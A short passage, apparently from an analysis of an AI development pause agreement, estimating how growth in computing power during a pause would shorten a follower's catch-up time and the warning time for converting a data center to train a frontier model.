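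The agreement expires only because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, the follower can catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.0. For a data center conversion, such growth would shorten the training run but not the preparation. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents would grow to 1.6 million in two years, and a run of 5e26 FLOP would take nine days instead of 145. Connecting the chips would then account for most of the remaining warning time, unless their owner had already connected them.
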